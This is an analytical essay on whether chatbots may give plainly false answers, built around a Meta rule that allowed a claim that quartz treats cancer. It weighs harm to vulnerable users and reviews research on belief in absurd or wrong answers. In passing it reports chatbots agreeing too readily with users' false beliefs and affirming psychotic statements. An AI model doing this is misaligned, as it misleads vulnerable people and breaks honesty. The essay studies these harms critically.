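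OpenAI has since revised the Spec. An August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI reorganised the document around five values in October. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Users can still explicitly override the kind of rule that covered lying in 2025.

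These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models do not always comply. OpenAI tested its models against the whole Spec and measured compliance of 72 per cent for GPT-4o and 87 per cent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking, with honesty among the areas that improved. Still, rules like these give a reviewer grounds to reject the crystal answer, which Meta's standards did not.

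### One sentence in three conversations

Suppose three people each receive the sentence about poking the stomach with quartz. The first asked for a short story about a fraudulent healer, who says it to a customer. The second teaches a class on health misinformation and asked for an example of a plainly false claim about cancer treatment. The third just had a diagnosis and asked how doctors treat stage 4 colon cancer.

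Both companies' rules allow the model to write the sentence for the novelist and the teacher. Anthropic would class the healer's line as performative. In an OpenAI example close to the teacher's request, a user writing a satirical article asks for made-up government statistics, and the model supplies an unemployment rate of 2.3 per cent from an invented report. OpenAI says this isn't lying, because the user has no "reasonable expectation of truth". The patient does have that expectation, and giving her the sentence breaks the rules.

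The sentence is equally false and equally absurd in all three conversations, so its absurdity can't explain why it is acceptable in some and not in others. The verdicts are the same for a subtle falsehood, such as the advice that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid fatty food. The healer can still say it, and the teacher can still use it. It is perhaps more useful to her than the quartz claim, since her students might not spot the error. The patient still should not be told it. In these cases, the verdict depends on the frame rather than on how obvious the falsehood is.

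The patient expects a true answer because she asked a question, and she expects it before she sees the reply. A defender might use OpenAI's phrase to argue that nobody can reasonably expect truth from a sentence about healing quartz. But if an absurd reply could cancel her expectation, a model would be excused from honesty whenever its answer was wrong enough.

A fictional frame can also end. If the novelist puts her story aside and asks whether quartz really helps, her question is sincere, and the model should answer truthfully even though the healer's speech is still on the screen. A harder case is a man who asks which crystals doctors use for colon cancer. His question assumes that doctors use them, and an overly agreeable model might go along with it. That would be a bad mistake, because he has not asked for fiction. The excuse depends on nobody believing the falsehood, and his question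 shows that he already half believes it. Guidance on false premises matters for questions like this.

The test can be hard to apply when a user loses track of what belongs to the game in a long role play, or when a developer sets up a fiction that the user never agreed to. But a reviewer usually finds it easier to see whether someone asked for a story than to guess how many readers would believe a sentence.

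### The cost to true statements

The strongest reason to care about a falsehood that nobody believes is that it can weaken trust in the speaker's other statements. Immanuel Kant thought that a liar does what he can to make people stop believing statements in general, and so wrongs everyone. That charge is more convincing against a system that answers questions from a large part of the world's population than against one student in a dean's office. Anthropic argues in its constitution that because Claude talks to so many people, a small dishonesty that looks harmless in one conversation can badly damage trust in the model. OpenAI likewise calls defaults such as truthfulness "anchors for trust and predictability".

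Suppose a chatbot answers 100 medical questions, 90 of them correctly, five with plausible errors and five with absurdities. A reader who spots and discards every absurdity has 95 answers left, of which 90, or about 95 per cent, are true. He would have the same 95 answers if the company had blocked the absurd ones. Sorensen's comparison with sarcasm holds for this reader, because he can discount whatever he recognises as absurd. A reader who spots none of the absurdities keeps all 100 answers, and his error rate is nearly twice as high.

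However, the careful reader doesn't know that only five subtle errors remain, so he has to estimate their number from the errors he can see, which are mostly the absurd ones. If he has read that doctors treat cancer with quartz, he has good reason to doubt the next answer, even if it correctly tells him that his symptoms need urgent attention. This suspicion does protect readers from subtle errors, which is why the defender counted it as a benefit, but with these figures it also falls on 18 true answers for every false one. Whether that is too much doubt depends on the stakes, since catching one dangerous dose might justify a lot of needless doubt.

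It also matters whether the company tolerates the falsehood or merely failed to prevent it. When Google corrected the glue answer, it gave people some reason to treat the error as an exception. Anyone who learns that a company knowingly lets false answers stand has reason to think such errors aren't exceptions, and should trust the product's true answers less, because nobody was making sure they were true.

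A company could avoid this complaint by giving up any claim to be believed. In Carson's terms, it would announce that it never gives its word, and a notice that any message may be inaccurate already partly does this. But if users took such a notice to mean that the company vouches for nothing the chatbot says, they would have no reason to ask it about cancer or anything else that matters to them. A court in Munich has remarked that unreliability would defeat the purpose of such a product.

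## The objection from the number of vulnerable users

A falsehood that fools only a very small share of the people who hear it can still fool many people if enough hear it. To show that the crystal answer is harmless, a defender of the excuse must show that nobody would believe it, but ordinary experience supports at most the claim that very few would. The difference between nobody and very few hardly matters for a pamphlet in a village shop, but for a chatbot with more than a billion users it could mean hundreds of people a year, or none, depending on a few quantities that both sides tend to leave vague.

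### The quantities to multiply

The expected harm from one falsehood in one week is a product of five factors:

expected harm = users × exposure × belief × action × severity

*Users* is the number of people who use the product that week. *Exposure* is the chance that one of them encounters this falsehood. *Belief* is the chance that a person who encounters it believes it, and *action* is the chance that a person who believes it acts on it. Belief and action together make up uptake. *Severity* is the average harm to a person who acts, in whatever unit suits the case, such as months of life lost.

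Only the first factor, the number of users, is well known. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and the research firm Sacra cites Adam Fry, an OpenAI product lead, giving the same number for ChatGPT in November. Exposure to the crystal answer is unknown because Reuters found the sentence in a rulebook rather than in a patient's chat. A developer could estimate exposure by asking its model the question many thousands of times and checking how often users ask it. Researchers have measured whether people believe plain falsehoods and, less often, whether they act on false health claims, but usually with different claims and readers.

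Poking the stomach with quartz does little damage, so how serious the harm is depends mostly on what the patient gives up for it. A patient who does it between chemotherapy sessions loses almost nothing, but one who does it instead of chemotherapy may lose much of the time he had left.

Each probability in the chain applies only to people who got through the previous step. The probability of belief must therefore be the rate among people who encounter the claim, which may differ a lot from the rate among the general public. The product also leaves out desperate patients who try the crystals without believing in them, so it understates the harm somewhat, and perhaps badly for a disease like this one.

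### How many users are vulnerable

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

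The Australian Psychological Society calculated that the first two rates came to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, based on the more than 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. At 1.2 billion users, the same rates would give 840,000 and 1.8 million. But the rates may have changed in the year since. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and its users changed.

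The weekly figures also don't show how many people have signs of psychosis or mania over a year. The total would be 840,000 if the same users showed signs every week, and nearly 44 million if the users were different each week. The true number lies somewhere in between. The yearly total matters because an episode can last a few weeks and leave a person as sceptical as he was before.

"Possible signs" are not a diagnosis, either. OpenAI compares the difficulty to screening for a rare disease, where even a good test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose one user in 10,000 is in a psychotic episode and software classifies 99 per cent of people correctly. Among a million users, it would find 99 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flag 9,999 who are well. OpenAI's software may be far more accurate, but small errors matter when the rate is as low as 0.07 per cent. The software also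 misses people in an episode who type nothing that reveals it.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from a week in December 2025. About one in 300 showed severe vulnerability, meaning that the user was in an acute crisis or another state that badly compromised their ability to cope and make decisions. That is several times OpenAI's share for psychosis and mania, but it counts conversations rather than people and covers more kinds of trouble, such as bereavement and medical emergencies. When the researchers compared the classifier with human raters, over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale, so some of the "severe" cases may have been moderate.

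Lack of knowledge is much more common than impaired judgement. In a 2003 national survey by the US Department of Education, 36 per cent of adults had basic health literacy or less. The survey is old, and it tested whether people could use documents such as drug labels, which is a different skill from recognising quackery. The World Health Organization estimated that 57 million people, or about 0.7 per cent of the world's population, had dementia in 2021. Most of them are old, so they presumably make up a smaller share of chatbot users.

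Minors, by contrast, use chatbots heavily. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025, and nearly a third said they used chatbots at least daily, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. EMARKETER reports from the same survey that 59 per cent used ChatGPT. OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that it automatically places users in a version with stronger protections if its software estimates that they are under 18. That should make some dangerous answers rarer, but it won't necessarily make answers more accurate.

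These groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people more than once. A 17-year-old in a first manic episode who struggles to read a drug label belongs to three of them. OpenAI says that its own three categories also overlap, so the share of its users in at least one of them is somewhere between 0.15 and 0.37 per cent. At 1.2 billion users, that is between 1.8 million and 4.4 million people.

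Belonging to a vulnerable group also doesn't mean believing any particular falsehood. Delusions are usually about something specific, and a man who is convinced that his neighbours are watching him may still find healing crystals silly. A suicidal nurse knows how hospitals treat cancer, and most 15-year-olds probably have a rough idea. Ignorance of medicine and an existing faith in crystals matter more to whether someone believes the crystal answer than any psychiatric diagnosis does, and different people would believe a false statement that someone has poisoned the tap water. OpenAI's figures therefore show that some people who read a chatbot's answers are not in full command of their judgement, but they are a poor guide to how many would believe in the quartz.

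### An illustration with invented rates

These rates are made up, and ChatGPT's user count is only an example of scale, since nothing suggests that ChatGPT gives the crystal answer. Suppose one user in a million sees the claim each week, 1 per cent of those people believe it, and 10 per cent of the believers act on it. The 1 per cent could arise if 2 per cent of readers are vulnerable in the relevant way, half of them believe the claim, and nobody else does.

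If believers were ten times as common among people who see the claim as among other users, twenty readers in a hundred would be vulnerable in that way, and ten would believe the claim.

| | Believers are 1% of those exposed | Believers are 10% of those exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Users in a week | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Meet the claim | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Believe it | 12 | 120 |
| Act on it | 1.2 | 12 |
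| Act on it in a year | about 62 | about 620 |

These totals are too uncertain to quote as estimates. If each of the three rates in the first column could be ten times too high or too low, the result could range from one person every 16 years to 62,000 people a year.

For fewer than one person a year to act on the claim, the chance that a given user meets it, believes it and acts on it in a given week must be below one in 62 billion. Anyone who calls the answer harmless is committed to a probability about that low. They may well be right about some falsehoods, but they can't know it merely from never having met anyone who would fall for them.

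The total also depends on what one counts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does the first part of the same calculation for models in use, multiplying the number of queries by the measured chance of a failure. It uses three definitions of failure. The narrowest covers only harmful outputs, while the broadest also includes gibberish and cases where the model did not refuse. Someone assessing Meta's rule must similarly choose whether to count only the one sentence about quartz or every answer that presents a useless remedy as standard cancer treatment. The wider count seems fairer, because Meta's drafters offered the sentence as an example of what contractors could accept. Even if each such falsehood reaches only a few people, the expected harms add up.

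### Why credulous users may meet it more often

There are several reasons to think that exposure and vulnerability go together, as in the second column. The most obvious is that many questions about stage 4 colon cancer probably come from patients and their families.

Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations with at least a moderate potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They found this potential in roughly 5 per cent of conversations about health and wellness, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software. The rate also rose with the user's vulnerability, but this is a correlation, and a classifier may detect distortion more easily when a user is visibly upset.

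How the beliefs were distorted is perhaps more telling. Claude usually agreed too readily with something the user already believed, and rarely made up a falsehood of its own. If other chatbots are similar, the person most likely to be told that quartz treats cancer is the one who suggested it, who is also the most likely to believe it. This makes it less plausible that absurd claims reach users at random and are laughed off.

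Age may work the same way. The University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis* cites data from the research organisation RAND showing that 13 per cent of Americans aged 12 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice. Among those aged 18 to 21, the peak years for the onset of psychosis, the figure is 22 per cent. Income may also work this way. The Washington Times (2026) reported that psychiatrists tested versions of ChatGPT with statements a psychotic person might make and found that the free version was the most likely to affirm them. The psychiatrists saw this as a particular problem for poorer users, who are at greater risk of psychosis.

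Absurdity can also sort readers. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asked why email fraudsters who lie about everything else mention a country that many people associate with fraud. Of the scam emails catalogued on one website, 51 per cent named Nigeria as the source of the money and 34 per cent named another West African country.

His answer starts from the fraudster's costs. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but each reply leads to a long correspondence, which is wasted if the other person backs out before paying. Let *d* be the share of people who would pay in the end, *G* the gain from each of them and *C* the cost of each failed correspondence. Corresponding with everybody is profitable only if *d* is greater than *C* / (*G* + *C*). The gain has to be more than 99 times the cost if one person in 100 would pay, and almost 100,000 times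 the cost if one in 100,000 would. A fraudster therefore wants replies only from people who would pay. A ridiculous story discourages the others at no cost, so the people who write back are mostly credulous.

Herley thinks a less outlandish email would almost certainly draw more replies, including more from people who would pay, but would bring in less profit because of the time spent on people who wouldn't. This supports the defender's claim that a blatant falsehood deceives fewer people than a subtle one. But the few people it does deceive are not a fair sample of the public, so a company can learn very little about the readers who take the crystal answer seriously by watching ordinary readers laugh at it.

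His explanation is a theoretical model, and Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he has no data on which emails succeed. Perhaps beginners send the old story because it takes little effort, and usually fail.

Even if Herley is right about fraud, the comparison with chatbots is imperfect. Everybody gets the fraudster's email, and the credulous identify themselves by replying, so the absurd story separates believers from sceptics without changing who sees it. Absurd answers from a chatbot would need time to change who sees them. A sceptic who gets one ridiculous medical answer may stop asking the chatbot about medicine, while a credulous user keeps asking. After a few months, the people still asking would probably be more credulous on average than those who started, though this is a guess.

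The fraudster also picks his story to make money from those who believe it. Nobody at Meta chose quartz to find gullible patients, and the company earns nothing when a patient believes the answer. This affects how much blame Meta deserves, though it makes no difference to the patient.

The last difference makes the chatbot look worse. A fraudster's costs protect most of the people he could cheat, because credulous people are rare and hard to identify. In one of Herley's examples, 2,000 people in a population of 200 million would pay if someone approached them, but the fraudster cannot pick them out well enough, and his most profitable strategy reaches only 80. Their rarity doesn't keep a chatbot from answering them, since one more answer costs very little and nobody has to decide whether a particular user is worth the trouble.

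### What a clean test leaves open

A company could respond by asking the model 10,000 medical questions. If no answer is anything like the crystal answer, its staff might reasonably feel that the danger is over.

Surgeons have made the same inference. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who reported a series of operations with no complications. They recommended the *rule of three*, which the statistician Hanley had published in 1983. If an event has not occurred in *n* trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is no higher than 3/*n*.

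The rule follows from the chance of seeing no events in *n* trials, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the true rate is *p*. For small *p* this is close to e^(−*np*), which falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. A rate above 3/*n* would therefore produce at least one event more than 95 per cent of the time.

So even if 10,000 test conversations produce no false answers, the rate of false answers could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If each of 1.2 billion users had one conversation of the tested kind a week, that rate would mean 360,000 false answers a week, 300 times as many as in the illustration. To bring the limit down to the illustration's one in a million, the company would need three million test conversations with no false answers.

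However, 360,000 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits out of caution may backfire in further calculations, and advises drawing on everything else one knows. A developer who knows that its model reliably explains chemotherapy has evidence that makes 3 in 10,000 look very pessimistic.

The rule also has a problem in the other direction, because it assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones. Staff who write test questions tend to write clear ones, while a user who half believes in crystals may talk about them for an hour before asking anything. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that even a representative test can miss rare failures, because evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while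 models in use process billions a day. They propose estimating how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer, even if it has not yet produced one, and projecting from the riskiest questions.

The same rule applies to research on readers. If researchers showed the crystal sentence to 300 adults and none believed it, the rate of belief could still be as high as 3/300, or 1 per cent, though most people would take the result as strong support for the excuse. A rate of 1 per cent led to 62 people a year in the first column. The study would also include only people well enough to take part.

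### Whether the argument proves too much

Almost any statement looks dangerous when its risk is multiplied by 1.2 billion users. Sixty-two people a year is about one user in 19 million, and true statements can do harm on that scale too. For example, an accurate account of the side effects of chemotherapy will frighten someone out of having it. If any expected harm were enough to forbid a statement, neither chatbots nor libraries could provide information about medicine.

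It would also be an exaggeration to conclude from the base rates that ChatGPT caused or worsened the illness of the 840,000 users who may show signs of psychosis or mania in a week. OpenAI notes that mental illness and distress exist in every society, so a large enough user base will include people experiencing them.

Documented cases of harm are also few. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* searched Vanderbilt University Medical Center's records and identified 28 patients with what the raters called AI psychosis in more than three years. It describes the phenomenon as "infrequent but real". Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who co-wrote a Danish study that searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, thinks that far more cases have gone undetected, according to Neuroscience News. This is a reasonable point, because a doctor has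 to ask about chatbots and then write down the answer. But a defender can fairly reply that these additional cases are only suspected.

Benefits also grow with the number of users. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that in any one week almost nine in ten of ChatGPT's teenage users use it to learn, look things up, build skills or get work done, and argues that keeping them away until adulthood would leave them less prepared. OpenAI is describing its own product, and the figure measures what teenagers use ChatGPT for, not whether they learn from it. Still, if a chatbot prompts a thousand people to see a doctor in time for each person it misleads, it does far more good than harm, and that ratio doesn't change with the number of users.

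This is a good reply to anyone who wants to withdraw the product, but it doesn't justify the crystal answer. Removing the account of side effects would deprive many patients of information, whereas the chatbot could drop the crystal answer and still do all the good it does elsewhere.

A rule against plain falsehoods will sometimes misfire and might block some good answers too. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 12 million users ask a medical question each week and that the rule makes the model withhold one good answer in 10,000. Then 1,200 people a week lose a good answer, as many as the rule spares the crystal one. Most of the people it spares would only have laughed, so a rule that misfires this often might well do more harm than good. If it misfired once in a million answers, only 12 people a week would lose a good one, and the rule would be much easier to defend. A company has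 to measure how often the rule misfires. The number of users doesn't settle whether the rule is worthwhile, since the number of people it helps and the number it harms grow together.

The number of users matters most when preventing the harm takes the same effort however many there are. Marking the crystal example as unacceptable takes one drafter about a minute, whether the product has a thousand users or a billion. At the rates in the first column, a user would act on the answer about once every 19,000 years if the product had a thousand users, and more than once a week if it had 1.2 billion. The company with a thousand users could reasonably spend that minute on something else.

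## Whether readers recognise plainly false statements

Calling the crystal answer harmless assumes that nearly all readers will see it is false. Psychologists have tested similar assumptions by asking people to rate the truth of sentences such as "The earth is a perfect square". Nearly everyone recognises that a sentence that absurd is false, but fewer people do so when a claim is merely outlandish. People are also poor at spotting wrong answers from a chatbot.

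### Repetition and the square Earth

Most of this research concerns the *illusory truth effect*, people's tendency to rate a statement as truer if they have come across it before. The usual explanation is that a familiar sentence is easier to take in, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs of publication bias, it estimated an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, which is fairly small. The effect matters here because someone who asks a chatbot about healing crystals has probably read claims about them already.

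Most of those studies used statements that participants could not easily judge. *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* (Pennycook, Cannon and Rand, 2018) also included absurd ones. Online participants rated how interesting they found some statements, answered unrelated questions for about two minutes, and then rated the truth of those statements and an equal number of new ones, from 1 ("definitely false") to 6 ("definitely true"). The 409 people in the final sample gave obscure false trivia, such as a claim that Angel Falls is in Brazil, an average rating of 3.39 when it was new and 3.77 when it was familiar. Absurd statements averaged 1.11 when new and 1.13 when familiar, a difference easily explained by chance.

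A defender of the excuse could hardly ask for a better result. But the experiment may have missed a real effect, because a rating that starts at the bottom of the scale has little room to show a small change. In 2019 Pennycook and two other psychologists worked out what such an effect would look like. In their model, each reader has an inner sense of how true a statement is, which varies at random around an average *p*, and calls the statement true if that sense exceeds 0.5. Repetition adds a fixed push *f*. If *σ* is the spread of the random variation, then

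share who call it true = Φ((*p* + *f* − 0.5) / *σ*)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. Take *σ* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.2, which are among the values they simulated. For an ambiguous statement, with *p* = 0.5, repetition raises the share from 50 to 66 per cent. For a very absurd one, with *p* = −1, the same push raises it from 0.13 to 0.47 per cent. An experiment with a few hundred participants would almost certainly miss the second change, although it more than triples the number of believers.

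Those percentages come from a bell curve, not from real readers. When the three psychologists asked 503 people to judge 80 statements ranging from absurd to undeniable, participants called 52 per cent of repeated statements true and 48 per cent of new ones. The effect was largest for statements that about half of the participants believed, and it faded towards both extremes. The model predicts this pattern if repetition makes every statement seem more true by the same amount. But repetition had almost no visible effect on the absurd statements, so the pattern is consistent with a hidden effect on them and doesn't demonstrate one.

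Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, looked for the hidden effect with a finer scale and more repetition. They showed 232 people in the United States eight absurd statements five times each, then asked them to rate those eight and eight new ones from −50 to +50. The statements included the claims that elephants run faster than cheetahs and that Benjamin Franklin lived 150 years. New statements averaged −43.57 and repeated ones −41.21.

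Repetition raised the statements' truth ratings by less than 2.4 points on a 100-point scale, and people still firmly rejected them. Only 53 per cent of participants rated the repeated statements as truer, while 28 per cent rated them as less true, perhaps because some people assume that an absurd claim they have seen before is a known hoax. The statements were also slightly less extreme than the square Earth example suggests, since up to a fifth of the people in the 2019 experiment had called some of them true.

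More repetition would presumably have a larger effect. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth kept rising, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Even if the increases did not shrink, a reader would have to see an absurd statement more than 90 times to move from −43.57 to the middle of Lacassagne's scale. Repetition alone is therefore unlikely to persuade an ordinary reader that the Earth is square.

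### Claims that are merely outlandish

Invented news stories are less absurd than a square Earth, and some people believe them. In earlier work, Pennycook and Rand found that people judged a set of fake political headlines accurate about 18 per cent of the time. One headline was about Donald Trump banning television shows that promoted gay activity.

In a second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues asked 949 people whether they would share each of 12 headlines, half of them fake, and then had them rate the accuracy of those and 12 new ones from 1 to 4. Seeing fake headlines once before raised their average rating from 1.65 to 1.77, which still means "not very accurate" or worse. That shift is too small to matter to the typical reader, but 73 people rated the familiar fake headlines as accurate on average, while only 38 did so for the new ones. The objection from vulnerable users concerns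 this small group.

The pattern is much the same for conspiracy theories. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, found that one repetition raised the average rating of conspiracy claims from 2.83 to 2.91 on a six-point scale, still on the false side. Their 296 participants also filled in a questionnaire about conspiracies in general. People who scored one standard deviation above average on it rated the specific claims roughly 0.9 points higher, so prior belief mattered about ten times as much as one repetition.

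None of these experiments included a statement like the one about crystals. That statement is probably less absurd than the claim that the Earth is square, which contradicts something children learn in school.

### Obvious to whom

Meta's drafters called the crystal claim "obviously incorrect", but people are bad at judging what will be obvious to others. Those who know something find it hard to set that knowledge aside when they predict what less informed people will think. The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named this problem the *curse of knowledge* in 1989.

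In 1990, Elizabeth Newton, then a graduate student in psychology at Stanford, asked people to tap out the rhythms of famous songs on a table. The tappers expected listeners to identify about half of the songs, but listeners identified 3 out of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads, while the listeners heard only knocking. Similarly, people who know the answer to a general-knowledge question tend to overestimate how many others know it.

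The drafters' own sense that the crystal answer was obviously wrong is weak evidence that readers would recognise it as wrong, especially if everyone who reviewed the document knew the same facts. The drafters may still have been right, since most adults have heard of chemotherapy and perhaps only a few would take the answer seriously.

Psychologists who need absurd statements for an experiment have people rate them first rather than rely on their own judgment. Bowes and Fazio had 96 people rate the plausibility of 80 conspiracy claims, then used the ratings to choose 36. One of these, that vaccines contain tiny devices for mind-control experiments, averaged 1.62 out of 6. They paired it with a false trivia statement, "A hurricane is a cyclone that occurs over land", which had averaged 1.65 in another group. Readers found the two about equally implausible, though a content drafter would probably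 call the first obviously incorrect and the second an easy mistake. Both scored well above the 1.11 for statements like the claim that the Earth is square.

A company could test its own examples the same way before calling any of them obviously false. Showing 50 sentences to a few hundred people is cheap. The test could miss the rare reader who believes a false statement, but it would catch errors that a large share of readers miss even though the drafters find them laughable.

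### Joke answers and random clicks

Some surveys seem to show that a few per cent of the public will believe anything. In 2013 the firm Public Policy Polling reported that 4 per cent of American voters said yes when asked whether shape-shifting reptilian people control the world. Bowes and Fazio mention this theory as one that millions of Americans may consider at least possible. A critic of the excuse might use 4 per cent as the rate of belief in the crystals. In the illustration with invented rates, this would raise the number of people who act on the claim from about 62 a year to about 250.

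Taking survey answers at face value would be a mistake, because some respondents are joking and others click without reading. The Pew Research Center once asked Americans in an online opt-in survey whether they held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12 per cent of those under 30 said yes, although the real share rounds to zero.

Careless answers distort estimates of rare beliefs far more than estimates of common ones. Suppose a share *c* of respondents pick "yes" or "no" at random, and a share *b* of the others truly believe the claim. The measured share of believers will then be *b*(1 − *c*) + *c*/2. If nobody believes in the lizards but 8 per cent of people answer at random, 4 per cent will appear to believe in them. If half of the public believes something, the same carelessness does not change the result.

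A few random answers can make it look as if some people believe plainly false statements. In the square-Earth experiment, 50 of the 515 people who finished admitted to having answered at random at some point, even though Pennycook and colleagues had promised to pay them regardless. The researchers left them out of the analysis. The remaining participants rated new absurd statements 1.11 on average on a six-point scale, where perfect recognition would have given 1. Random answers average 3.5, so the whole excess could be explained if just over 4 per cent of the remaining answers were random. About half of those would fall on the "true" side of the scale, which could be misread as evidence that 2 per cent of Americans think the Earth is square. Random answers may also account for reports of drinking or gargling bleach in a 2020 survey of Americans.

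A critic of the excuse therefore can't use such percentages as estimates of belief, and a defender can't treat all of them as noise. If 2 per cent of answers are careless, the survey cannot distinguish a true rate of zero from one of 0.1 per cent, and 0.1 per cent of a large readership can be many people.

Carelessness also can't easily explain the results on repetition, because someone who clicks at random does so for new and familiar headlines alike. Some of the 38 people who rated new fake headlines as accurate may have been joking or not paying attention, but that would not explain why the number rose to 73 for familiar ones.

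### Wrong answers from a chatbot

People in these experiments read isolated sentences and knew they were supposed to judge them. A chatbot's answer is fluent prose that replies to a question and comes from a product that is usually right. These differences seem to matter a great deal to whether readers recognise a false statement.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test, reported in *When Should I Trust This?*. Four of the six authors worked at Meta during the research, in the first half of 2025. The team showed each of 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly a screenshot of one exchange with a chatbot, about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. Half of the versions contained a wrong answer. Participants had to look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds and then rate the answer's accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely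 accurate).

Participants gave correct answers an average accuracy rating of 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. The difference is statistically significant but only about a sixth of a standard deviation, and on average participants rated the wrong answers as more accurate than inaccurate.

None of the errors was as absurd as the quartz, but some would look blatant to a reader who knew the subject. The wrong drug answer would alarm a pharmacist, because it gave a starting dose of labetalol of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg, and a maximum of 7,400 mg a day instead of 2,400. The wrong physics answer gave acceleration as force multiplied by mass instead of divided by it, which implies that a heavier block speeds up more under the same push. The wrong houseplant answer recommended watering a snake plant every day and putting it in direct sunlight, which anyone who had lost a plant that way would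 recognise as bad advice. Among participants who also saw some sign of the chatbot's confidence, the gap between right and wrong answers did not differ reliably across the three topics. People trusted the medical answers less overall, right or wrong.

The same researchers separately surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI. About 45 per cent were quite or extremely confident that they could evaluate the accuracy of a chatbot's answers, which seems too high given the experiment's results. Respondents were on average neutral about the statement "I don't fact-check AI responses unless the information seems obviously false". People who check only what seems obviously false will still be misled by a plainly false answer if they don't notice that it is false.

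Shruthi Shekar and colleagues (2025) found much the same with medical advice. They gave 300 people answers to health questions, written either by doctors or by a language model. Physicians had already graded the model's answers as high or low in accuracy. Participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow them. They mostly missed errors that the physicians could see, as the curse of knowledge would lead one to expect.

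Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) varied who wrote a piece of health information and who was labelled as its author. The 142 people in their online survey trusted text by a language model more than text by human professionals, but they trusted any text more if its label credited a human professional. A laboratory study with 40 people supported both findings. The researchers did not vary accuracy, so the results don't show that readers overlook errors. They do suggest that trust depends heavily on how an answer reads and where readers think it came from, and neither helps readers much in spotting a well-written falsehood.

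Basic medical training does not solve the problem either. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, gave 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, four versions of a chatbot with the same health content. These workers are typically women with a high-school education who support mothers and newborns in their own villages. They most liked the version that gave advice through stories about other health workers, and often trusted it even when its advice was wrong. The version that spoke for the health department was the least popular, but its official tone led them to cross-check what it said. The differences grew when official guidance conflicted with local conditions.

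That result is uncomfortable for Meta, whose chatbots often play a friend or companion. A false claim that readers would dismiss as ridiculous on a leaflet may be more persuasive from a character they like. However, a sample of 61 people in one Indian state is weak evidence for predicting how Meta's users would respond.

A defender can fairly object that all these errors were plausible to a layman, and that nobody in these studies asked readers about quartz. None of the experiments varied how blatant an error was while keeping the question, length and tone the same. Researchers could easily do this by writing five answers to one question about colon cancer, ranging from a slightly wrong survival rate to the crystals, and giving each answer to a different group. Ratings would presumably fall as the answers got worse. The experiment would show how quickly they fall, and whether an absurd answer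 in a chatbot's usual reassuring style is rated as low as the claim that the Earth is square.

### Whether a disclaimer supplies what is missing

A company might respond that it warns its users. A warning can lower a reader's trust in everything the chatbot produces, or it can help him pick out the false answers. If he rates true answers 4 out of 5 and false ones 3.5, a warning that lowers both ratings by half a point makes him more distrustful but no better at telling them apart. Lower trust may still protect him from acting on a false answer, but it reduces his willingness to act on a true one just as much.

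Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, measured the first effect. They assigned 500 American adults to five groups. A comparison group of 116 people saw only the standard line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the chat. The other four groups first worked through cards about the risks of language models, each with an example of a bad answer and an explanation of what was wrong with it. The cards covered either general risks or health risks, with or without an account of how the models work. Everyone then read the same five health conversations, with real answers from ChatGPT.

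People who saw the cards reported less trust in AI for health information, averaging 2.73 out of 5 against 3.13 in the comparison group. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones. In the comparison group, people who knew least about language models trusted them most, and the cards brought such people's trust closer to that of better-informed people. The cards also made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to an ordinary search for medical questions. These are respectable results for the users a company should worry about.

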